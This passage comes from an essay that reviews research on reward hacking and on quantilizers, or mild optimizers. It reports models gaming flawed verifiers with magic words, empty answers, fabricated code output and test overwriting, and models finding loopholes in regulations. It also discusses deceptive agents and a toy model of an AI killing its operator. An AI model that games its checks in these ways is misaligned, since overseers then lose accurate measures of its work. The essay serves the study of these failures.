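where η sets the speed of learning and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. If J is positive, wrong answers eventually die out, however many mistakes the verifier makes. If J is zero, the model learns nothing. If J is negative, training makes it worse. Language models that the researchers trained to write Python code followed the same pattern.

Noise can also lower the final result, because real training has to end. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of faulty verifiers, reports that the Python experiments gave final scores of about 15 or 16 with a J of 0.3, compared with 21 with an accurate verifier. The review also describes experiments in which Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards for 40% of the questions in a mathematics exercise. One model still reached 72% accuracy, compared with 76% without the errors. Another collapsed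 when they reversed only 30%, which the formula doesn't predict.

Apart from that exception, these results favor the proxy view. Training harder against a verifier that was often wrong kept helping, as long as its mistakes were random and it was right more often than chance.

Other faults are far more harmful. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, trained language models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, where a computer can check every answer exactly. They used the same training method each time and changed only the verifier's faults:

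| Fault in the verifier | Effect on true accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| None | Reached 85.6% |
| Random mistakes | Usually rose more slowly to a similar level |
| Rejects correct answers in a common format | Rose more slowly to a similar level |
| Accepts wrong answers that are close | Stalled below the normal level |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | Stalled at 64.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | Fell to 0.6% |

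The last two faults look almost identical, but the models responded to them very differently. With "Certainly", a model began its answer with that word and then mostly did the sum correctly. With "python", it wrote a short program and made up the output, in one case giving about −33.05 for the sum above, whose correct answer is 79.637.

The verifier's error rate at the start of training predicted the result poorly. Even if the verifier made very few mistakes at first because the model had not yet learned how to cause them, training could still collapse. In one comparison, a verifier with more errors did less damage than one with fewer. Gupta and Joshi report that the damage depended on how often the model already used the trigger for these errors and how much reward it gained by using it. The model never exploited a trigger that worked only half the time.

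Occasional accurate checks had limited benefit. With an exact verifier at every tenth step, training that would have stalled was only delayed, but preventing a collapse required one at every second step. Even then, the model kept using the trigger word.

The proxy view predicts the differences in this table, and the strength view can't easily explain them, since the amount of training was comparable throughout. Defenders of the strength view can still argue that every run used enough optimization to exploit an easily found fault, and that weaker training might have missed it.

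### Faults that nobody put in on purpose

The verifiers that developers use have faults too, and some are harmless. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examined a widely used set of tests for short programming tasks. The tests let some wrong programs pass. In Gupta and Joshi's summary, these leaks added 8.37 points to the training score, but accuracy on new tasks changed by only 0.2 points. The model didn't learn to exploit the leaks further in 800 steps of training.

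Language models acting as judges have done much worse. Gupta and Joshi describe a judge, studied by Zhao and colleagues, that tended to approve anything that began like reasoning. After a model was trained against this judge, 94% of its outputs consisted of the phrase "Thought Process:". In an experiment by Li, Wu and Liu, five of ten training runs on mathematics collapsed, mostly because the judge accepted empty answers and the model learned to give them.

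Li and colleagues then retrained the judges on the tricks they had found. This prevented all eight collapses they had seen across two sets of problems. But a fresh search, more intensive than the model's own, found new tricks that fooled the retrained judges between 9% and 31% of the time.

A better verifier sometimes removes the problem, at least for the length of the experiment. Helff and colleagues gave models logic puzzles that required inferring a general rule from examples. The original verifier tested only whether the rule gave the right label for each example, so the models learned to list the labels instead of finding a rule. From about step 250, the verifier's score and true performance diverged. They stayed close when the verifier also tested whether the answer still worked after the objects had been renamed.

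A verifier's accuracy on a fixed set of answers only roughly predicts its value in training. Gupta and Joshi cite work by Yan and colleagues in which judges with an accuracy of 81% or less left a model worse than it started, while judges with 92% or more improved it. But in another experiment, replacing a mathematics checker with a far more accurate one added only 0.8 points. Training gains little if the more accurate checker mostly corrects harmless mistakes. A developer could also fix nearly all of a verifier's mistakes and still leave the one that ruins training.

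### More capable models

A score that works for a weak model may fail for a strong one. Gupta and Joshi report on a verifier that had no answer key and had to judge each answer on its own. The same verifier caught 68% of the wrong answers from weak models but only 17% from strong ones, whose mistakes were presumably harder to spot. Both views can explain this result, since the proxy became less accurate because the models producing the answers were more capable.

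Persistence has a similar effect. In an audit that the review covers, Rajan (2026) used an automated attacker to look for incorrect code that would pass a standard set of programming tests. The attacker succeeded on 18.4% of the tasks in one attempt and on 28.5% when it could learn from its failures. In Helff and colleagues' logic puzzles, models also took the shortcut more often when they reasoned for longer or had more training.

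Capability alone isn't enough to make a model cheat. Thaman (2026) tested 13 leading models on tasks that required them to use software tools, and the share of tasks in which they exploited the grading ranged from zero to 22.3%. A model that can do the tasks without ever exploiting the grading is evidence against the idea that strong systems cheat by default. When Thaman made the grading harder to exploit, the rate fell from 6.5% to 0.8% and the models completed just as many tasks. The grading is the proxy here, so this result is what we would expect if the proxy view is right.

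A model's earlier training also matters, because even a few examples of cheating can make an exploit easier to learn. Khalifa and colleagues set up a programming exercise in which models could overwrite the tests. Only two of eight models learned to do this through reinforcement learning alone. In another experiment, six models first imitated worked examples from another model, 1.2% of which contained cheating. Two of the six began to cheat within 100 steps of further training, and their true performance collapsed.

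Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, compared different ways of searching for loopholes in a much more realistic setting. They simulated 32 real regulations as they stood before amendments closed their loopholes. They then trained a language model to get the best outcome it could, without telling it to look for loopholes. Whenever it found one, they added a rule against it and continued.

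Reinforcement learning rediscovered 61% of the known loopholes. Best-of-n sampling found 54% with the same number of attempts, but it wasn't given the added rules, so the comparison isn't quite fair. Repeated prompting, which was given them, found 43%. The model's training data may have described some of these loopholes, but the model also found ways around the rules of invented worlds. Each new rule tended to redirect the search toward subtler gaps, and the process didn't converge.

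This is good evidence that stronger search finds more of the errors in a flawed set of rules. It is weaker evidence about rules without gaps, because the rules in every simulation had gaps. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a survey of such cases, argues that the behavior comes from a combination of causes. A score leaves out much of what people want, strong optimization pushes a model to exploit those omissions, and models and evaluators adapt to each other's blind spots. This describes the evidence reasonably well, but removing the first cause would have a different effect from removing the second. If the score left nothing out, strong optimization would be welcome. Removing the optimization would prevent the harm from a flawed score, but it would also prevent any useful work.

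### When the "true" score is wrong too

Most of these experiments share the weakness that their "true" reward is another model or test. In Gao and colleagues' riddle, the answer with the highest proxy score out of 30,000 was a long sentence about potholes that let in water and damage passing vehicles. The gold model scored it 0.55 and "A sponge" 0.48, though a person would presumably have preferred "A sponge". The curves therefore measure how far one model's scores diverge from another's, and human preferences could differ from both.

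*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), another study in Gupta and Joshi's review, used one set of models as judges in training and a separate "gold" judge to measure true quality. When the training judges were weak, models learned to exploit them, and the gold judge's scores revealed it. When the training judges could reason, models learned to write answers that fooled the gold judge too, so the gold scores hid the damage and made training appear to go well.

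A better judge doesn't help if its criteria are wrong. Mahmoud and colleagues trained a model with a strong judge that followed a written list of criteria. The judge applied the list quite reliably, but other judges, comparing the answers without the list, preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% of the questions.

The arithmetic experiments avoid this problem because a sum has one right answer. But they are very far from the cases that worry people, since their worst outcome was a model that could no longer add and subtract. Likewise, Liu and colleagues let their model exploit regulations only in a simulation, where another language model generated the outcomes.

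For the same reason, the lack of any catastrophe in these studies is weak evidence against the strength view. If Yudkowsky's argument about testing is right, the worst failures would appear only in far more capable systems. The evidence for the proxy view is similarly limited. That view has held up where the errors were a magic word or an empty answer, but nobody has tested whether removing the errors people can find would be enough for a system that can find many more.

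## Which view the case against mild optimizers assumes

The usual objection to mild optimizers is that they can be safe or useful, but not both. Laid out in full, it runs:

1. Plans that would achieve a transformative outcome are extremely rare in any base distribution that people have good reason to trust.
2. A mild optimizer that starts from such a distribution must therefore select very hard to find one.
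3. Selecting that hard is unsafe.
4. So a mild optimizer is either too weak to achieve a transformative outcome or unsafe.

The argument is valid. Proponents of the strength and proxy views can both accept the claim that hard selection is unsafe, but each group means something different by it, and what the argument proves depends on which meaning is right.

### Jermyn's version

In *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, Jermyn considers a language model that people ask to describe how a good person would do a task. A single sample should be about as safe and capable as a random good person. To get more capability, people can ask for a good and extremely capable person, or draw many samples and keep the best. With enough samples, the model might describe the work of a great biologist on the best day of her life, or of a biologist more able than anyone now living. It might also write what a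 deceptive AI would write while pretending to be that biologist. Jermyn concludes that a quantilizer is more dangerous than the model it samples from to the extent that it is more powerful.

One commenter replied that quantilizers are meant to be safer than other kinds of system when the base distribution is safe and light filtering is enough for the task, and that nobody proposed them as a way to make such models safer. The commenter thought flaws in the base distribution mattered more than any loss of safety from filtering. This is a good defense of quantilizers for ordinary tasks, but it does not extend to transformative ones if those need heavy filtering.

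Another commenter suggested asking the model only for pretty good biology research, feeding the results back into it, and asking again, so that its standard for pretty good research would gradually rise. Jermyn thought this was better than asking for superhuman research directly, but he could imagine a gradual path from an average human to a very dangerous system. The quantilizer's guarantee also weakens with each round, because the factor of 1/q multiplies, as it did when the city hired three teachers in a row.

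Arbital describes the other half of the dilemma, in which the system is too weak. Because a quantilizer guards against the worst possible placement of hidden harms, it never aims too narrowly at an outcome that was very unlikely to begin with, however good that outcome looks. If good long-run outcomes are improbable, it will probably fail to reach them.

### How rare transformative plans are

The premise about rarity depends on which source of outputs we trust. Mathematicians had failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis for 167 years, so a proof was extremely rare among human attempts. Claude and the mathematician guiding it found the machine-checked proof described earlier in about six weeks. A quantilizer that sampled from Claude's attempts would have needed far less selection than one that sampled from people's, but people have less experience of what a powerful AI's outputs lead to. The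 case against mild optimizers assumes that more capable sources are less trusted, which is often true, though no theorem requires it.

Rarity also depends on what counts as one plan. A breakthrough that may be a one-in-a-billion result for one scientist's day of work is normal for a whole field's century of work. Carey mentions two projects that would imitate human reasoning, by copying brains in software or by dividing a problem among many small acts of human thought. He thinks they could produce a faster thinker but not a better one. Speed might be enough for some purposes, since a research community running a thousand times faster would do a century of work in about five weeks. It wouldn't have to select for rare plans. But nobody has seen how such a community would behave, so this approach also gives up some trust in return for ability.

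### What "unsafe" can mean

Jermyn gives three reasons why heavy selection is unsafe, and they are easy to confuse. The first is that it removes the formal limit on how much worse the system's actions can be than normal human actions. The second is that very capable agents take riskier actions. The third is that a large sample is more likely to include a plan from a deceptive agent.

The loss of a formal limit concerns what people can prove, so defenders of either view can accept it. The claim that powerful actions are risky in themselves assumes the strength view. The deceptive agent is a problem for the proxy, because the agent's plan gets chosen by looking better than it is.

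The quantilizer's guarantee, which limits expected harm to 1/q times that of the base distribution, supports only the point about proof. Suppose that one plan in a billion is transformative, and that people set q to one in a billion to match. The quantilizer can then make any plan up to a billion times as likely as it was. If one plan in a trillion hides a disaster, the risk is at most

1,000,000,000 × 1/1,000,000,000,000 = 0.1%.

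The guarantee is still useful here, even though the selection is very strong. But if one plan in a million hides a disaster, the same calculation limits the probability of disaster to 100,000%. A probability can't exceed 100%, so the guarantee is useless in that case.

The risk can be low even when the guarantee is empty. Suppose the disasters are spread among the plans at random, regardless of score. The top billionth then contains the same proportion of disasters as the rest, so selecting from it adds no danger, and the risk from the quantilizer is still one in a million.

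One can picture the search as a billion random draws from which the system returns the highest-scoring one. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) notes that whether this method finds a rare exploit depends on the number of draws and on how common the exploit is among the possible draws. A billion draws have only about a 0.1% chance of including a one-in-a-trillion disaster, whatever its score. They will include about a thousand one-in-a-million disasters, but the system returns one of those only if it outscores everything else in the sample.

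More generally, if d is the share of all plans that are disastrous and h is the share of the disastrous plans that score above the cut,

risk = d × h / q.

When disasters are unrelated to score, h equals q and the risk is just d. In the one-in-a-million case, the risk reaches 50% if one disastrous plan in 2,000 scores above the cutoff. Because such a small minority of disasters can make the risk high, knowing how common disasters are overall helps little without knowing how they score. The two views disagree about h, and the guarantee contains no information about it.

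### If transformative plans are dangerous however people score them

Rob Bensinger defends the strength view's answer in MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023). He imagines drawing a plan at random from all the plans that anyone could write down, with shorter plans more likely. People know only that the plan would achieve something superhumanly ambitious, such as a fast simulation of a human brain. Bensinger thinks that carrying it out would almost certainly kill everyone. He writes that the danger is "in the task itself", because the task requires a lot of knowledge and technology that could also do many other dangerous things. The plan is also more likely to succeed if it includes gathering resources and removing threats, and people are both a resource and a threat.

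This can be true even if ordinary plans are very safe. Suppose again that one plan in a million is disastrous and one in a billion is transformative. If 99% of the transformative plans are disasters, those disasters make up only about a thousandth of all disasters. Someone who studied random plans, or even random disasters, would rarely come across one, but a quantilizer set to find transformative plans would choose a disaster 99% of the time.

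If Bensinger is right about nearly all such plans, a more accurate score does little good, because there are almost no safe plans for it to pick out. But then the argument doesn't depend on the optimizer being mild. A maximizer or a committee of people that came up with the same plan would do the same harm. The argument becomes a case against attempting the task with any system, and gives developers no reason to replace a mild optimizer with some other design.

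Defenders of the strength view can fairly answer that people proposed mild optimizers because they hoped to get safety without first getting the objective right. If mild optimizers can't provide that on the tasks where people most need it, the failure matters even if every other design fails there too.

### A toy model of dangerous success

The forum post *The murderous shortcut* calculates when success and disaster coincide. An AI has to build a tower of toy bricks with a human operator nearby. At each step it places a normal brick with probability 1/4, places a wobbly brick with probability 1/4, or does nothing. After safety training, it has a 1 in 10²⁰ chance of pressing a button that kills the operator and also places a brick. The tower is finished only if the AI places a brick at every step. The post then selects only the runs that finish the tower, much as a quantilizer with a very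 small q would.

In one version, both kinds of brick are fine, so killing the operator is just one more way to place a brick. The operator is likely to survive until the tower is tens of billions of billions of bricks tall.

In the other version, the operator is clumsy and knocks the tower over if it contains a wobbly brick. Once he is dead, the AI can use wobbly bricks freely, which doubles its options at every later step. The odds of murder therefore double with each brick added to the tower. Among successful runs, the risk of murder is about 1 in 22,000 with 50 bricks, 60% with 65, and 99.9% with 75. For a tower of 1,000 bricks, safety training would have to reduce the chance of pressing the button to about 1 in 2¹⁰⁰⁰.

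The important difference is whether the harmful act opens up more ways to succeed, not how strong the selection is. Finishing the 65-brick tower with the clumsy operator and finishing a 129-brick tower with the other operator both take about 129 bits of selection, but in the second case the risk of murder is less than one in 10^17. The quantilizer's guarantee gives no useful bound on the risk in either case.

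The post's author expects real ways of gaining power to resemble the button in the clumsy operator's version. An AI that copied itself onto 1,000 servers, for example, would have far more options for as long as the copies ran. If that is right, long and difficult tasks could be much more dangerous than short ones, even for a system that almost never misbehaves at any single step. The author cautions that the model leaves out a lot, including human oversight, and considers it more interesting than alarming.

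The proxy view can explain this result too. The AI's target includes the bricks but not the operator's life. If a finished tower counted only when the operator was alive, no successful run would include a murder, even though the 65-brick tower would take slightly stronger selection, about 130 bits instead of 129.

### Which plans the search starts from

Bensinger's claim is about plans drawn at random, weighted by length, from all the plans people could write, whereas a quantilizer usually draws from plans that people might make. He thinks current AI methods are closer to the first kind of sampling. In the comments on *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin*, Quintin Pope objected that anyone can describe any training process as random sampling from some distribution. Pope argued that to conclude the results will be deadly, Bensinger has to say which distribution he means and how it differs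 from the one behind human plans. Pope also thought that training on human data gives AI systems at least some human tendencies.

Another commenter offered Bensinger a better formulation. Human plans have special features that come from human biology and culture. AI systems will lack these features, so their plans will differ from a person's far more than any two people's plans differ. This version depends less on an arbitrary list of plans, but it turns the conclusion into a prediction about how AI systems generalize from human data.

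Somebody else questioned whether deadly plans would dominate even if shorter plans were more likely to come up. A full plan for taking over the world might be longer than a harmless plan that just does the job, which would make the harmless plan more likely. A system that chose the plan with the highest possible chance of success would still choose the deadly one, but a system that took the first plan that seemed good enough might not, in which case mildness would be useful.

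History offers a little evidence about the human distribution. Synthetic fertilizer changed the world as much as almost any invention, and people are better off with it, even though the same chemistry supplied explosives for two world wars. But we could not observe a history in which an invention had killed everyone, so the record is bound to look better than the odds were.

Bensinger allows that safe transformative plans are possible. He writes that people need a system that draws on "a much narrower space of plans", powerful enough for one task that saves the world but far less dangerous than the rest. In effect, he is asking for a better base distribution. He doubts anyone knows how to build one, which is a different objection from saying that mildness can't work.

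### If the proxy fails that far out

On the proxy view, the risk depends on how many harmful plans the proxy ranks near the top. That number varies by proxy, so the conclusion about mild optimizers holds only for some proxies.

Suppose again that one plan in a billion is transformative, that these plans are good and outscore all the ordinary ones, and that a few disastrous plans score higher still. The table compares a quantilizer that picks from the top billionth of plans with a stronger search that takes the best of a trillion.

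| Share of plans that are high-scoring disasters | Risk from the stronger search | Risk from the quantilizer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0 | 0 |
| 1 in 100 trillion | 1% | 0.001% |
| 1 in a trillion | 63% | 0.1% |
| 1 in 100 billion | over 99.99% | 1% |
| 1 in 10 billion | nearly 100% | 10% |
| 1 in a billion | nearly 100% | 100% |

Mildness is unnecessary in the top rows, because the proxy is excellent and even the stronger search is safe. It isn't enough in the bottom rows, where the proxy is bad. In the rows between, the quantilizer can complete the task at a risk people might accept, while the stronger search would probably end in disaster.

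If people will accept a risk of 1%, this middle range runs from one high-scoring disaster in 100 trillion plans to one in 100 billion, a factor of 1,000. The stronger search also exceeds what the task requires by a factor of 1,000, since it looks through a trillion plans for something that turns up once in a billion. With a lower tolerance for risk, both ends of the range would shift, but it would still span a factor of about 1,000.

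The width of the range therefore depends on how much strength a system has to spare. If the task needed a one-in-a-trillion plan, the quantilizer would have to search as hard as its rival, and mildness would gain nothing. If the system could search a trillion trillion plans, limiting its search to a billion would make an enormous difference. This partly reverses the usual objection, because mildness adds little when a task is hard for a system, but the ability to stop early becomes more valuable as systems develop beyond what the task needs. Arbital makes the related point that mildness puts less pressure on other parts of a design that may be flawed.

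Where the range lies depends on the proxy's worst errors. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-$N$ Inference-time Scaling* illustrates this with unsafe answers that pass an automated check. If 1% of all answers are like this and outscore every safe answer, the highest-scoring of 100 sampled answers is unsafe at least 63% of the time, and the highest-scoring of 500 at least 99% of the time. If the unsafe answers don't score unusually well, a larger sample doesn't necessarily make an unsafe choice more likely. The paper also proves that the check and the score can both have tiny average errors and still lead to an unsafe choice almost every time.

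### Cases where mildness costs too much or isn't needed

The table doesn't show what is lost by optimizing less strongly. According to Carey, a quantilizer beats plain imitation only if there is a "sweet-spot" of actions that are fairly common in the base distribution but much better than average. The extra risk isn't worth taking if the best actions are hardly better than typical ones, and if they are much better but extremely rare, a quantilizer selective enough to find them loses its guarantee. Carey hoped that quantilizers could do some tasks large enough to change the world's prospects, but thought "the jury is still out" and that experiments would have to decide. Marklund and colleagues' theorem, Goldilocks' Law, guarantees a helpful level of optimization for some proxy, but that level may be too weak for a task of that size.

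At the other extreme, even maximizing a poor proxy can leave people better off than they were. In the forthcoming philosophy paper *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth examines a world with x units of happiness and y units of beauty. True value is x + y, the proxy counts only happiness, and limited resources mean that 2ˣ + 2ʸ can't exceed 20. Maximizing the proxy produces about 4.25 units of happiness and no beauty. True value rises slightly, from 4 to about 4.25, if the world began with 2 units of each, but falls from 6 to about 4.25 if it began with 3 of each.

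A mild optimizer could do better in both cases. If it uses spare resources first and stops when more happiness would mean less beauty, it reaches a true value of 6 from the poorer starting point and about 6.6 from the richer one. The best possible value is also about 6.6. Most of the benefit comes before the system has to give up anything the proxy leaves out.

Neth uses the example to show that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem about neglected goals doesn't by itself guarantee a loss. In it, beauty can't go below zero, so the world that began with little beauty doesn't end up worse. For an AI that could do large-scale harm, the lower limit may be very low.

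### Attempting less

People who hold the strength view have the most reason to recommend limiting AI systems to work that needs only light selection, or to problems with few connections to the rest of the world. The commenter under Jermyn's post had a similar use in mind for quantilizers. The drawback is that people would forgo transformative results or get them more slowly.

Taylor suggested a compromise that MIRI calls "targeted impact". The system would have to keep its impact low only in a specified domain and could have large effects elsewhere. This might bring more of the benefits of maximization without a proportional increase in harm. Jermyn couldn't see how it would improve on an ordinary quantilizer, because it seemed to lead to the same algorithm, and he asked readers to explain what he had missed. Even if it works, people would have to know in advance which parts of the world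 needed protecting.

People who hold the proxy view can object that keeping to weaker tasks gives up too much, because they think some transformative plans are safe and optimizing a good enough score would find them. They can add that developers may attempt transformative tasks anyway, in which case it is better that they use a system that searches only as hard as it must. In the table, the quantilizer is never riskier than the stronger search. But the table assumes that the stronger search goes further than the quantilizer, and a developer reassured by the word "mild" might take on a task they would otherwise have avoided.

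### Improving the objective

On the proxy view, the main remedy is a better objective. In the table, reducing high-scoring disasters from one plan in a billion to one in 100 billion lowers the quantilizer's chance of disaster from 100% to 1%. The improvements have to correct errors near the top of the ranking, since correcting ordinary mistakes lower down would change nothing in the table.

*Whether or Where?* (2026) proposes a test to find where a proxy starts to fail in systems that generate many answers and return the one with the highest score. People judge the true quality of a sample of answers, see how quality changes from the lowest-ranked to the highest, and use the result to limit how many answers the system may choose from. The test uses only the ranking of the scores, so stretching or compressing them doesn't change the result. Methods that use only the scores need no human judgments,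 but they can't directly show whether the highest-scoring answers are good.

The best reply for defenders of the strength view is that this kind of testing is impractical for the plans in the table. It can work for chat answers, where people can judge a large sample and a bad answer usually does little harm. But to be 95% confident that fewer than one in 100 billion plans was a high-scoring disaster, people would have to judge about 300 billion random plans and find no such disasters. They could be sure about many of those plans only by carrying them out. The proxy view may be right about the cause of the danger, but if people can't tell which row of the table describes their situation, they may have to act as though the strength view were true.

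That reply is strong against testing by random sampling but less strong against other kinds of evidence. People can examine how a proof checker works and prove that it accepts only valid proofs, so nobody checks one by trying billions of random proofs. If people understood equally well how an objective scores plans for the whole world, most of the 300 billion tests would be unnecessary, but no one is close to that understanding.

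### Finding better plans to choose from

Both views give people a reason to improve the base distribution. If q matches the share of plans that are transformative, the guarantee limits the risk to

share of plans that are disastrous / share of plans that are transformative.

A better base distribution has to lower the ratio of disasters to transformative plans. If it makes both more common by the same factor, the search looks milder but the limit on the risk stays the same.

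Jermyn's request for an "extremely capable" person might have this problem. It should produce more brilliant plans, but he notes that it also raises the odds of bad outcomes. For example, the model might describe a well-meaning biologist whose invention makes it easier to engineer a pandemic. Staying close to the base distribution can limit how much selection adds to the dangers already in it, but can't remove those dangers.

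A good base distribution can also make up for some faults in the objective. MIRI gives the example of a system that has to reduce cancer rates and could do so by spreading another fatal disease. This plan might score highly, but a quantilizer will rarely choose it if its probability under the base distribution is low enough. The distribution then carries information about what people want that is missing from the score. This works best for values that people's ordinary behavior reveals and is least reliable for choices that nobody has faced.
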